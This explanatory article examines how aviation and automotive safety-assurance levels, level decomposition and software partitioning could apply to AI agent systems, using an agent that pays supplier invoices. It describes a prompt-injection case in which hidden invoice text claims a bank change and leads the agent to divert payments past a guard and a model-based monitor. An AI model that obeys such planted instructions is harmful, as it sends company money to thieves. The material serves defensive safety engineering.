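# Assigning graded assurance levels to the components of AI agent systems

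## Assurance levels and the parts of an AI agent system

An assurance level is a grade that engineers give to one component of a larger system to set how much evidence they must have before they rely on that component. The worse the harm to which the component's failure could contribute, the more evidence they need. Aircraft makers have worked this way for decades, using a scale of five lettered levels, and car makers now do too, using four. An AI agent system is also made of components: a language model that reads text and proposes actions, ordinary software that carries the actions out, and usually some checks that can stop them. It is an open question whether this method would work for such a system, mainly because strong evidence about the language model is so hard to get.

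### Harm and evidence

The vocabulary comes from safety engineering. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for managing hazards in military equipment, defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to a mishap, meaning an unplanned event that kills or injures people or damages equipment, property or the environment. Severity is the size of a mishap's potential consequences, and risk combines severity with probability. The standard has four severity categories, each with thresholds for injury and financial loss: negligible (a loss under $100,000), marginal (from $100,000), critical (from $1 million) and catastrophic (from $10 million, or a death).

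A component's criticality is how severe the consequences are if it fails. A component that does no harm by itself can still be highly critical. The Department of Defense uses the term "safety-critical item" for any hardware or software that could contribute to a critical or catastrophic mishap, and for anything engineers install to prevent one. A fire suppression system starts no fires, but its criticality depends on the severity of the fires it is meant to put out.

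Assurance, in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, means "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds or will hold. The grounds are things like test results, code reviews and proofs. An assurance level is then a rule about how many of these a component needs, and of what quality. (The Department of Defense has a close relative, the "level of rigor", which sets how deeply and broadly engineers must analyse and verify a software function.)

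In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) separate safety from assurance. They call for one judgment of how safe a system is and another of how confident anyone can be in that assessment. The safety judgment might be that the failure rate is below one in a billion per hour. The confidence in that judgment might be 95%, which means expecting to be wrong one time in twenty.

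Suppose a team tests a fraud checker on 300 forged invoices and it catches every one. A checker that misses 1 forgery in 100 would pass that test only about 5% of the time, so the team can be roughly 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 1 in 100. But a checker that misses 1 in 1,000 would pass 74% of the time, and one that misses 1 in 10,000 would pass 97% of the time, so the test barely distinguishes between them. To claim a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, the team would need to test about 30,000 forged invoices without a single miss. Those invoices would also have to resemble the ones fraudsters will send in the future, and fraudsters have a strong incentive to make theirs different.

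Engineers can also raise safety without raising confidence much. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of adding a second, independently developed component that runs beside the first so that the system can compare their results. This probably makes the system a good deal safer, but it is very hard to say by how much, so assurance improves less than safety.

Some recent proposals for AI agents make the same separation. In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) rate 40 capabilities of a released agent from 0 to 3 and record the strength of the evidence for each rating on a separate scale, from documentation to independent testing. Their precedent is the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, whose levels EAL1 to EAL7 indicate how rigorously a product was evaluated, regardless of its security functions. They tried AgentStripes on 30 public agent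 repositories using only code and documentation, which limited every release to at most two of the seven stripes because the scheme requires evidence from actual runs for anything higher. The grades also depended heavily on the evidence supplied. When the language models acting as judges saw the same evidence again, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same, compared with only 11 of 22 when the evidence changed.

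A stripe indicates how much a release has demonstrated so far, whereas an assurance level in aviation is a requirement set in advance according to the potential harm. *R-BED* (2026), another framework for evaluating AI systems, is closer to the aviation approach. It rates a safeguard as present, designed, observed or verified, in ascending order. A safeguard that misses its threshold when measured stays at "designed", and a team that measures its own safeguard can reach "observed" at most. If a safety claim about a high-consequence hazard relies on a safeguard, that safeguard must reach "observed" and is expected to reach "verified", which requires an independent party.

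### The parts of an agent

An AI agent system has at least one generative model, plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools, according to NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. The scaffold, which many developers call a "harness", is the conventional program around the model. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes a harness as "the software scaffolding around a model".

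The scaffold calls the model in a loop. On each turn it assembles the context, which is everything the model receives for that call, including instructions, documents and the results of earlier actions. Context has a size limit, so on long tasks scaffolds summarise or drop old material, but it is hard to know in advance which parts a later step will need. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes one remedy, which is to keep a complete log of the session outside the context, where the scaffold can consult it again. Memory is what the agent writes down to read in a later session.

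Tools are functions outside the model that the agent can call, such as search, code execution or payment. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes how the work is divided between the model and the application, which matters a lot for grading. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, and the model returns a tool call containing a tool's name and arguments. The application's code then runs the function and sends back the output, and the model either finishes or requests another call. A model with a payment tool therefore only produces text requesting a payment, and a conventional program must act on that text for the payment to go ahead.

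Many tools need credentials, the keys and passwords that authorise an action. Anthropic's engineers first kept credentials in the same container where they ran the code their model wrote, so an attacker could steal them just by getting the model to read its own environment. The engineers later moved the credentials to a vault outside that container. A proxy now fetches a credential when a tool call needs one, and the harness never receives it.

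The remaining parts are the checks, which are either guards or monitors. A guard is a check in conventional code that can block an action before it runs. A monitor is a model-based check on what the agent reads, proposes or does. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) instead sorts checks by the job they do, into verifiers that check facts and policy compliance and supervisors that enforce budgets and stopping rules. For assurance, what a check consists of matters more, because an engineer can read a guard's code and work out what it will do with a given payment. Nobody can currently do that with a monitor, so the evidence for it has to come from testing.

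### An agent that pays suppliers

Take a company that pays about 2,000 supplier invoices a month and gives the work to an agent. The agent can read the company's vendor records but cannot change them. One payment goes like this:

1. A supplier e-mails an invoice for $48,200. The scaffold puts the e-mail into the model's context, next to the company's standing instructions and the list of tools.
2. The model requests a lookup of the vendor record. The scaffold runs the lookup and adds the result, which includes the supplier's bank account, to the context.
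3. The model drafts a payment, in the form of a call to the bank tool with a payee, an account number and an amount.
4. The guard fetches the vendor record for itself and compares account numbers. It also compares the amount with a limit of $250,000. If either comparison fails, it blocks the payment.
5. The monitor, a second language model, reads the e-mail and the draft and either approves the payment or holds it for a clerk.
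6. The scaffold calls the bank tool, with a credential from the vault. The model picks an accounting code for the ledger, and may save a note about the supplier to memory.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes a similar but lower-stakes agent, which files the receipts from a business trip and may stop to ask its user when a hotel charge breaks a rule. The accounts-payable agent has no user on hand to ask, and most invoices are paid without a person checking anything first.

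The agent also reads e-mail from strangers, which exposes it to prompt injection. A prompt injection consists of instructions planted in data that a model reads, which the model may follow as if they came from its user. An invoice might state, in white type on a white page, that the supplier has changed banks and that the finance department has approved the new account. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such text and monitors live traffic for attacks, but it tells customers that even together these measures are no guarantee. Bloomfield and Rushby use the classical definitions, in which security concerns harm that the environment does to a system and safety concerns harm that the system does to its environment. A prompt injection involves both kinds of harm, because the e-mail corrupts the agent, which then sends money to the wrong account.

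Here are three ways for this agent to fail.

- Wrong ledger code: the model books printer paper under travel, and an accountant moves it at the end of the month.
- Double payment: a supplier sends the same $180,000 invoice twice under different numbers, the model drafts both payments and the monitor approves both. The company gets its money back after some weeks of phone calls.
- Diverted payments: planted instructions change the account number on payments to several large suppliers, a bug in the guard lets the new account through, and the monitor accepts the explanation in the e-mail. By the time a supplier complains, $12 million has gone.

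By the Department of Defense's money thresholds these are negligible, marginal and catastrophic. (This borrows the thresholds loosely, since the standard has repairs, clean-up and penalties in mind, not theft. A company would set its own figures, and for a small firm the catastrophic line is a great deal lower than $10 million.)

Each component's criticality depends on the worst of these failures to which it could contribute. A routine that formats ledger entries can contribute to nothing worse than a wrong ledger code if it cannot affect anything else. The guard and the vault are there to prevent diverted payments, so they get the highest criticality even though neither proposes payments. The monitor gets it too if anyone is relying on it to catch diverted payments. The model can contribute to all three failures, so under the plain rule it needs as much evidence as any other component, but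 it has the least evidence available. Most of the disagreement over grading agents is about what to do with that result.

### Why grade the parts at all

This exercise is a small piece of hazard analysis, which Bloomfield and Rushby place third in a process of eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system should do in it, and look for circumstances in which the two together could cause harm. They write safety requirements to address those hazards and check that the requirements cover them. Then they specify how the system will work, build it, and verify it against the requirements. Finally, they write an assurance case, a structured argument that all this justifies putting the system into use.

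A component has no criticality apart from its role, because hazards arise in the environment. The US aviation regulator, for example, certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, but assesses software only as part of a particular function in a particular airplane. Similarly, a language model needs far less evidence when it summarises newsletters than when it drafts payments. The model's developer usually doesn't know how a customer will use it, so the early steps fall to whoever builds the agent. The later steps, specification and verification, are hard because they depend on understanding how a component works, and nobody understands learned components in much detail.

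Grading does not address a hazard that the analysis missed. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification. They trace failures instead to requirements that did not cover the hazards, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the consequences of a single faulty sensor. Similarly, a company whose analysis never considered diverted payments could verify its guard perfectly against a list of hazards that omits them.

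Grading helps a company decide where to spend a limited verification budget. Aviation's verification record rests mostly on code review, static analysis (automated inspection of code without running it) and testing, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "slow and expensive". A critical system needs confidence orders of magnitude greater than an everyday one, and in their view a team needs different methods to reach it, not just more effort with its current ones. Few companies could afford that for every part of an accounts-payable agent, and most parts don't need it. Ordinary testing is enough for the ledger formatter, so the expensive work can go into the guard. This holds only if a fault in the formatter cannot disable the guard, which is why the aircraft and car standards combine their levels with partitioning, the mechanisms that keep a fault from spreading through shared resources.

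There are four views on how to assign assurance levels in agent systems. The first is to assure the code around the model, so that a thoroughly verified guard meets the high level and the model does not have to. The second is to combine several model-based checks, in the hope that if one misses an error, such as a bad payment, another will catch it. The third is to grade the whole deployment. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) does this by tying claims about an agent's reliability to its autonomy, setting, permissions and containment. The fourth, and most restrictive, is to limit models to low levels and keep them out of any role where a failure would be severe.

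Which view looks best depends on three questions. Does isolation survive when components exchange text, given that a model may treat any text as an instruction? Do model components fail independently, or would an invoice that fools the payment model also fool the monitor? Can the kinds of evidence that people now know how to collect justify a high assurance level for a model?

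## How aircraft and car standards assign levels

Aviation engineers assign a level to a function, such as showing the pilots their airspeed, before deciding which computer will perform it. Car engineers assign a level to a safety goal, such as not losing the brakes. In both industries, the parts then inherit the level. For AI agents, the most important rules are those that let a part have a lower level than the function it serves.

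### From failure condition to level in aviation

The first step is a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers list the functions of the airplane and its systems and work out what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance on airliner systems in the US, recommends doing this early, using service experience and engineering judgment, and updating it as the design develops. Engineers also have to consider combinations of failures, because several that are minor individually can be hazardous together.

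Each failure condition gets one of five severities, and each severity has a maximum probability and a DAL. The last two columns below show how many objectives DO-178C, aviation's software standard, sets for each level and how many of those someone other than the developer must check.

| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour | DAL | Objectives | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
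| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the airplane | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | Distress or injuries, much higher workload | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | Discomfort, slightly higher workload | about 10⁻³ or less | D | 26 | 2 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience, such as a dead entertainment screen | no limit | E | 0 | 0 |

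The figure of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that faulty systems caused roughly a tenth of them. It therefore set a limit of one such accident per ten million hours for all systems together. The authority then assumed that an airplane had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that limit. The FAA has kept the number because the results in service have been acceptable, but doesn't treat it as an accident-rate goal. A calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

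Also, no single failure, however improbable, may cause a catastrophic failure condition. The FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless engineers can show that they are independent. If the accounts-payable agent's payment model and monitor were copies of one language model, the company would have to show that no invoice could make both fail before it counted them as two barriers.

The FAA requires manufacturers to eliminate latent failures, which are failures that nobody notices, where practical. They usually do this by adding something that detects the failure. Where that isn't practical, one accepted method is to keep the product of the failure rate and the time the failure can go undetected below 1 in 1,000. If a protection has a 1 in 1,000 chance of not working at any moment, the rest of the system must fail no more than about once in a million hours for the combined rate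 to reach one in a billion per hour. The company's guard could also have a latent failure. If it stopped comparing account numbers, nobody would notice as long as every invoice was genuine. The company could easily test for this by sending a forged invoice through the guard every morning. That would reveal a guard that had stopped working, but not one with a bug that the forgery doesn't trigger.

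These probabilities work for parts that wear out or break. A programming mistake is in every copy of the software from the first day, and there is no table of failure rates for it. The FAA calls it an error rather than a failure, and notes that engineers used to find errors in simple systems by testing them exhaustively. Complex systems have too many states for that, so manufacturers use development assurance instead, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. DALs grade the rigour of this work, which increases with the severity of the potential effects.

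Engineers assign DALs using ARP4754, a procedure published by the engineering association SAE International and now in revision B. According to LDRA's *DO 178C Technical Briefing*, they determine a DAL from the severity of the failure conditions and then allocate it to the subsystems. Patmos Engineering's *ARP 4754A Introduction* explains that revision A introduced separate names for the two stages. A function gets an FDAL, and each piece of hardware or software that helps perform it, called an item, gets an IDAL.

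For the accounts-payable agent, the company would first assign levels to functions. "Pay the supplier's own account" would get level A if diverted payments are classed as catastrophic, and "use the right ledger code" would get a level near the bottom. The model, the guard and the monitor would all inherit level A from the payment function, though the company may be able to lower some of those levels by accounting for how the components back each other up.

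### What the software levels require

DO-178C lists objectives and leaves developers much freedom in how to meet them. At level D, developers must write down what the software should do and test the finished program against it, but nobody has to review the source code. The largest step is from D to C, which adds 36 objectives. Most of them cover the detailed design and the code, and one requires tests that run every statement. Level B adds seven more, including tests that make every decision in the code evaluate to both true and false.

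Level A adds only two objectives. The better known is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, which the guard can illustrate. The guard should let a payment through only if the account numbers match *and* the amount is within the limit. If a programmer types "or" instead of "and", a tester could try one payment where both conditions hold and one where neither does, and the faulty guard would pass both tests. Those tests run every line and take the decision both ways, but they miss that the guard would let through a payment of up to $250,000 to any account.

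MC/DC requires tests in which each condition changes the outcome by itself. The tester therefore has to try a wrong account with an acceptable amount, which exposes the bug. A good tester working from the requirements would have tried this anyway, but level A makes it compulsory. A decision with n conditions usually needs n + 1 such tests, compared with 2ⁿ to try every combination.

The other new objective requires developers to also verify machine code that the compiler adds and that they cannot trace to the source. The bigger change from B to A is who does the checking, since the number of objectives that need independence rises from 18 to 30.

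These standards assume that someone can trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it. The main obstacle to giving a language model one of these levels is that, unlike a guard, it has no such lines.

### Severity, exposure and controllability in cars

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses three ratings where aviation relies mainly on severity. Engineers pair a malfunction with a driving situation and rate the pair:

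| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare situation | At least 99% of drivers avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Less than 1% of driving time | At least 90% avoid harm |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | 1% to 10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% avoid harm |
| 4 | – | More than 10% of driving time | – |

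Exposure is how often the car is in the situation being assessed, regardless of how often the part fails. An unreliable brake and an excellent one get the same ASIL, because the ASIL determines how good the brake has to be.

The standard has a table that turns the 36 combinations into levels, but there is a shortcut that reproduces it. Add the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is QM, so ordinary quality management suffices. Only one combination gives D, three give C, six give B and eight give A, which leaves half the table as QM. (Each scale also has a zero class, for example for no injuries, and a zero means that the hazard needs no ASIL.)

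Losing braking on all four wheels at speed could kill people (S3), cars spend much of their time at speed (E4), and few drivers could avoid a crash (C3). These ratings add up to 10, which gives level D. If only the rear brakes fail, the front brakes still do most of the stopping and most drivers would cope, so controllability drops to C2 and the level to C. Total loss of braking at walking pace in a car park might rate S1, E3 and C2, which add up to 6 and give QM. The safety goal "do not lose braking" covers every situation in which the brakes could fail completely, so it takes the highest level among them, D.

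The shortcut also shows the trade-offs in the table. One step on any scale changes the requirement by one level, so going from E4 to E3, very roughly a tenfold drop in exposure, lowers the requirement as much as going from probable death to severe injury. Reasonable people could disagree about whether those two changes should count equally.

Controllability is a useful idea for agents. If the accounts-payable agent pays a supplier twice, the supplier can return the money. If it pays a thief, often nobody can undo the payment, and no clerk is watching most invoices. Exposure is much less useful because fraud, unlike black ice on a road, doesn't happen by chance. A fraudster who finds an invoice layout that confuses the model will use it every time, even if it appears in only one of ten thousand honest invoices. Aviation's probabilities have the same limitation. The FAA leaves sabotage out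 of the external events in its safety analysis, and the industry deals with deliberate attacks under separate security standards. The severity ratings are the part worth borrowing for an agent that reads strangers' e-mail.

### Splitting a level between two components

Building everything to ASIL D would be very expensive, so ISO 26262 allows decomposition. Two redundant elements can share one requirement, each at a lower level, if they are sufficiently independent. The permitted splits for D are:

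- B(D) + B(D)
- C(D) + A(D)
- D(D) + QM(D)

The letter in brackets is the level of the original requirement. It is kept because some work must still be done at that level, including combining the two elements and testing the result. If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the two levels in a split always add up to the original. The same rule applies to lower levels, so C becomes B(C) + A(C) or C(C) + QM(C). Engineers may also split either of the resulting requirements again.

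In a car with electronic brakes, B(D) + B(D) could mean two controllers, either of which can stop the car. D(D) + QM(D) could mean a complex controller, built under ordinary quality management, that handles everyday braking, and a simple level D unit that takes over when that controller malfunctions. Agent developers would want the second arrangement, with the language model as the QM component and the guard as the D component.

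The sum does not show whether the halves are independent. Suppose that each controller fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. If just 5% of each controller's failures have a cause that also disables the other controller, such as a shared power supply or the same bug, both fail about once in 20,000 demands, fifty times as often. ISO 26262 therefore requires engineers to look for common causes and to show that neither half can disable the other (freedom from interference).

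In aviation, assigning levels starts with the functional failure set, which *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (2008), an FAA conference presentation, defines as a member, or a group of members, whose anomalous behaviour leads to a top-level failure condition. If the set has only one member and the condition is catastrophic, that member gets level A. If several members must fail together to cause that condition, ARP4754 allows either one member at level A with the others no lower than C, or two members at level B with any others no lower than C.

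The relief depends on two kinds of independence, both listed in the contents of *ARP-4754A Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems*. Functional independence means that the functions differ enough that one mistaken requirement does not affect both. Item development independence means that the items' developers worked separately enough not to repeat each other's mistakes. Two functions can have functional independence without item development independence, for example if they run on the same operating system. The shared item then gets level A, whatever levels the two functions have.

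A payment is diverted only if the model drafts a wrong account number, the guard lets it through and the monitor approves it. These three form a functional failure set. Under the car rules, if the independence holds, the company could put the guard at D(D) and the model at QM(D). Under the aviation rules, a level A guard still leaves the model at C, with 62 software objectives that nobody knows how to meet for a language model. The two industries therefore disagree on whether a good enough guard removes the need for serious evidence about the component behind it, and only the car standard supports using an unassured model behind a strong guard.

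Some older standards are stricter about the part that joins the halves. Redmill's *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (2000) describes a British defence standard that let two independent level 3 components provide a level 4 function, but only if a level 4 "combinator" brought their results together. Redmill had also heard an engineer claim that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3" under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. IEC 61508 had no such rule at the time, though its 2010 edition allows a gain of one level for two sufficiently independent elements. Redmill considered it dangerous to repeat such formulas without their conditions. Independence between two pieces of software is the hardest condition to meet, and experiments have cast a good deal of doubt on it.

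### Why DAL, ASIL and SIL do not translate

Levels from different industries measure different things. Tables that line them up are still common, and are convenient for engineers who change industries. They usually put ASIL D beside SIL 3 and roughly level with DAL A or B.

A DAL depends on how severe the effects of a failure would be. An ASIL also depends on how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous and whether the driver could control it. A SIL, the safety integrity level in IEC 61508, sets a target for how often a safety function may fail dangerously, based on how much risk the function has to remove. For functions in continuous use, SIL 1 means between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and each further level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4, which means between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. For functions that rarely have to act, the target is a probability of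 dangerous failure each time the function is needed.

Suppose a factory press would kill someone about once in ten years without protection, and the owner will tolerate one death in 20,000 years. The protection may then fail at most once in 2,000 demands, which puts it in SIL 3. If the owner redesigns the press so that it would kill only once in 200 years without protection, the protection may fail once in 100 demands, and SIL 2 is enough. A level based on severity alone would have stayed the same, because an accident would still kill someone.

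A car fault that can kill, and that no driver can control, gets only ASIL A if it matters only in very rare situations (severity 3 + exposure 1 + controllability 3 = 7). ASIL A is the lowest ASIL, whereas DAL A is the highest DAL. The top levels also cover different amounts of harm, since the worst case is roughly the death of everyone in a full passenger van for ASIL D and in a full airliner for DAL A. ISO 26262 does not include a conversion from ASILs to SILs.

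Redmill found that standards using the term "SIL" derived it in different ways. IEC 61508 based it on the risk reduction needed, a British guideline for car software used controllability, and the defence standard combined severity with the failure probability of any earlier safeguard. He also objected to calling a product "a SIL 3 pump", since safety depends on what the pump is for. Advertising a "level A language model" would be the same mistake.

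### What a level is evidence of

The main objection to all these schemes is that a level reflects how carefully people worked, while the people relying on it want to know how often the system will fail. To show by testing, with 95% confidence, that software fails less than once in a billion hours, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine. So the standards prescribe methods instead. Redmill quotes a fallacy identified by Hamilton and Rees, roughly that a system is SIL 3 because it had to be SIL 3 and the team followed the SIL 3 process. He argues that the team can properly claim only that it followed the process and generated the appropriate evidence.

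Bishop (2005) goes further in *SILs and Software*, arguing that there is no technical basis for linking the methods recommended at each SIL to the failure rate in its band. One reason is that the number of faults grows with program size. A process that leaves 3 faults in every thousand lines leaves 3 in a thousand-line program and 3,000 in a million-line program, although both followed the same rules.

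He tested the link on a real project that had used a SIL 1 process. The developers had found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, in its 200,000 lines of new code. From the trend in fault discovery, he estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained when final testing began. A fault that causes failures often will probably show up in testing, and one that causes them very rarely does little harm, so the worst case is a fault somewhere between the two. With N faults left after T hours of testing, the expected failure rate is at most N/(eT), where e is about 2.718. The final tests lasted 1,060 hours, which gave a worst case of one dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours, while the SIL 1 band starts at one every 100,000 hours.

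The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the estimate was probably pessimistic. But even interpreting that record generously, Bishop estimated only about 14,000 hours between dangerous failures, about a seventh of the band's minimum. The system was still adequate for its job because other safeguards limited the harm. He calculated that the same process would have met the SIL 1 target for a program of 10,000 lines, which is encouraging for developers of guards much shorter than that.

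Service records could give a better answer, and railways have long ones. In *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, Short (2019) added up the public figures he could find for the operating hours of SIL 4 signalling equipment, which came to 710 million hours with no accident caused by an unsafe failure. Counting one accident, to be cautious, gives a rate of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which looks like a strong result for SIL 4.

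But a SIL concerns unsafe failures, most of which cause no accident. In Britain, trains passed a red signal in potentially dangerous circumstances about 500 times for every accident that resulted. Short assumed a similar ratio for signalling faults and concluded that the data supported only SIL 2, which is 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ unsafe failures per hour. When he added plausible guesses for the equipment he couldn't count, the rate fell to about 10⁻⁸, at the edge of SIL 4. He treated the question as open for lack of data, even after three decades and tens of thousands of installed units.

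Defenders of the levels can point to aviation's clean record on verification, which manufacturers achieved with methods that Bloomfield and Rushby call quite elementary. That record is strong evidence that the work behind the upper DALs removes most of the errors that would bring an airplane down. It is weaker evidence about any particular level, because airliners also have redundant systems and trained pilots, and nobody has built the same flight software to both level A and level C to compare them. Short's distinction also applies here, because accident records leave out the failures that a pilot or a backup caught. Short does cite Shooman's analysis of US aviation data, which found signs of fewer than 10⁻⁷ failures per hour in software that could contribute to a catastrophe. That rate is impressive, but its upper limit is still a hundred times the figure in the table.

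The rationale for individual objectives is also thin. The edition before DO-178C gave little or no explanation of how each one contributes to safety. Holloway and Graydon's *Explicate ’78* (2018), a NASA report for the FAA, is part of a project to write out the argument that the current edition leaves implicit. A level A guard would therefore have no measured failure rate, but it would be built using practices with an excellent record in one industry, which is still far more support than anyone can offer for a language model.

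The accidents that did happen came from the step before verification. MCAS, a function in the Boeing 737 MAX's flight control software, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the airplane was close to stalling. The software did what its requirements specified, but it relied on one sensor at a time. In 2018 and 2019, false readings triggered it repeatedly on two flights, and 346 people died.

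The severity rating played a part. Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as major, assuming that the pilots would recognise it and respond within seconds. The rule against single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, so this rating allowed a design with one sensor. Congress later instructed the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilot response times, and the 2024 guidance does so. Manufacturers who rely on the crew to act must now verify that the crew will recognise the problem and can reasonably be expected to respond in time. The FAA still does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors.

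A company could repeat this mistake with its accounts-payable agent. Suppose no clerk is involved with most invoices, but someone in the hazard assessment assumes that a clerk would notice a diverted payment and recall the money. The team therefore rates the hazard as marginal and gives the guard a low level and no backup. The engineers then verify the guard correctly, but to a level that is too low.

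## How aircraft and car standards isolate components

Suppose the routine that formats ledger entries runs in the same program as the guard. They share memory, so a bug in the routine could overwrite the guard's $250,000 limit or change an account number after the guard has checked it. The routine could then contribute to a diverted payment, so the company would have to build it to the guard's level. Under DO-178C, the routine would have to meet 71 objectives instead of the 26 for level D, even though the worst error in its own output would be a wrong ledger code.

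Aircraft and car engineers both follow the rule that if a fault can spread from a component with a lower assurance level to one with a higher level, the first component needs the same assurance as the second. AUTOSAR (2024), a partnership of car companies that publishes standard software designs, explains that when components have different ASILs, ISO 26262 requires developers to either develop all the software to the highest ASIL or ensure freedom from interference.

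Besides the cost, developing everything to the highest level can make a system less safe. Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, notes that it discourages autopilot developers from adding inessential features, even useful ones like continuous self-tests. Similarly, if the program that runs the company's morning test with a forged invoice had to meet level A because it ran beside the guard, the company would probably do without the test.

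### From separate computers to shared ones

For a long time, aircraft makers achieved isolation with almost no extra effort because they gave each function, such as the autopilot, its own computer. The computers exchanged little except sensor and control data. Engineers call this a federated architecture. A fault in one computer could not corrupt the memory of another because they shared no memory.

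This arrangement was wasteful because each critical function needed its own backups, typically at least four copies of the computer for the primary flight controls and three for the autopilot. A large airliner of the 1990s could carry as many as 50 processors, and a single faulty one might still prevent takeoff because no other could do its work. Rushby argues that the separation also harmed safety. The autothrottle controlled thrust and the autopilot controlled pitch, but a change in either affects the other, so the two systems often worked against each other. Engineers added more modes to compensate, which made it easier for pilots to misunderstand what the automation was doing.

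Integrated modular avionics (IMA) runs several functions on one shared computer system. This saves hardware and lets the functions coordinate, but it also lets a faulty function take all the processor's time or overwrite another function's data. Partitioning is meant to control only this added hazard. It doesn't protect a function from a broken processor, which would be just as harmful in a federated system. Engineers deal with processor failures by adding backups.

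Rushby's example of the hazard is Phobos 1, a Soviet Mars probe. In his account, a keyboard buffer, which holds typed characters until the software is ready for them, overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function, ending the mission. Other accounts blame a faulty command from the ground. Such an overflow might not harm the keyboard software itself, so that software could pass all its tests. Showing that software has no unintended effects is generally much harder than showing that it does its job. Rushby therefore recommends partitioning even between two level A functions.

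### How good partitioning has to be

Rushby's "Gold Standard" uses the federated architecture as its benchmark. A partitioned system should keep faults from spreading as effectively as an ideal system in which each partition has its own processor and devices, and a dedicated line for every connection to another partition. The ideal system is easy to picture, but developers can't test their software on it because it doesn't exist.

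Rushby also gives an alternative version, which he credits to engineers at Collins. A program must work the same way, and just as fast, whatever the programs in other partitions do. This version is more practical because developers can test their program on the real computer while the other partitions are empty or contain simple stand-ins. If the partitioning works, the program will behave the same way once the real programs are running in those partitions. The company could test its guard this way, and the results would still be valid after it replaced the language model, which it might do several times a year.

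### Partitioning memory and devices

Spatial partitioning stops software in one partition from changing another partition's code or private data, or from controlling that partition's devices. Most computers do this with a memory management unit (MMU), a circuit that checks each memory address a program uses against a table of what that program may read and write. Only the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, can change the table. When the kernel switches partitions, it saves the processor's register values and loads the next partition's, so each program continues as if it had the processor to itself.

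Devices can bypass these checks. Disks, for example, often write directly to memory without going through the MMU, so a faulty program could make a disk overwrite another partition's data. One remedy is to cut or hard-wire some of the device's address lines so that it cannot reach the rest of the memory. If several partitions send commands to the same device, Rushby recommends giving the device its own partition, with software that checks the commands. He reports that the Clementine spacecraft was lost for lack of such a check. A software fault sent garbage over a shared connection, and an attached device executed it as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit.

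The company's bank connection is a device in this sense. If any part of the scaffold can call the bank directly, a bug there could send a payment without the guard's approval. The proxy that fetches the bank credential should therefore accept only payments that the guard has approved.

### Partitioning time

Temporal partitioning ensures that one partition cannot affect the service another gets from shared resources, including how soon and how regularly that service comes. The simplest method is a fixed schedule. Suppose a partition gets 20 milliseconds in every 100. When its time is up, a timer returns control to the kernel, which starts the next partition whether or not the last one has finished. An event that arrives just after the slot ends waits 80 milliseconds for a response, a delay called latency. Engineers also limit jitter, the variation in the timing of repeated work, because some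 control tasks must read a sensor within a millisecond of the scheduled time.

Fixed slots put awkward restrictions on developers. When a pilot presses a button, the signal would normally interrupt whatever is running, which would take time from a partition that doesn't use the button. So the kernel has to hold the signal back, or the right partition has to check the button in its own slot. A partition also can't wait for a reply from another partition, because a faulty one might never reply. It has to leave a request, carry on, and check for the reply in a later slot.

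None of this works if the kernel is badly designed. Many computers have a watchdog, a timer that restarts the machine unless the software keeps resetting it. A design fault in the Magellan spacecraft left a program running in a loop that did nothing except reset the watchdog, so the watchdog did not restart the computer and other components had to.

Timing is an easier problem for the accounts-payable agent than for an airplane, which needs its flight controls continuously. A late payment usually costs the company very little. If the proxy refuses every payment that lacks the guard's approval, a guard that hangs delays payments but does not enable theft.

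### ARINC 653 and multicore chips

ARINC 653, a standard from an airline engineering committee, defines the interface between avionics applications and the operating system. It covers partitions, which have fixed memory and a repeating schedule of time slots, and the calls applications use to run tasks and exchange messages. It also specifies a health monitor, which detects listed errors and handles them at the level of the task, the partition or the whole module. The interface is meant to let developers write an application once and run it on different computers.

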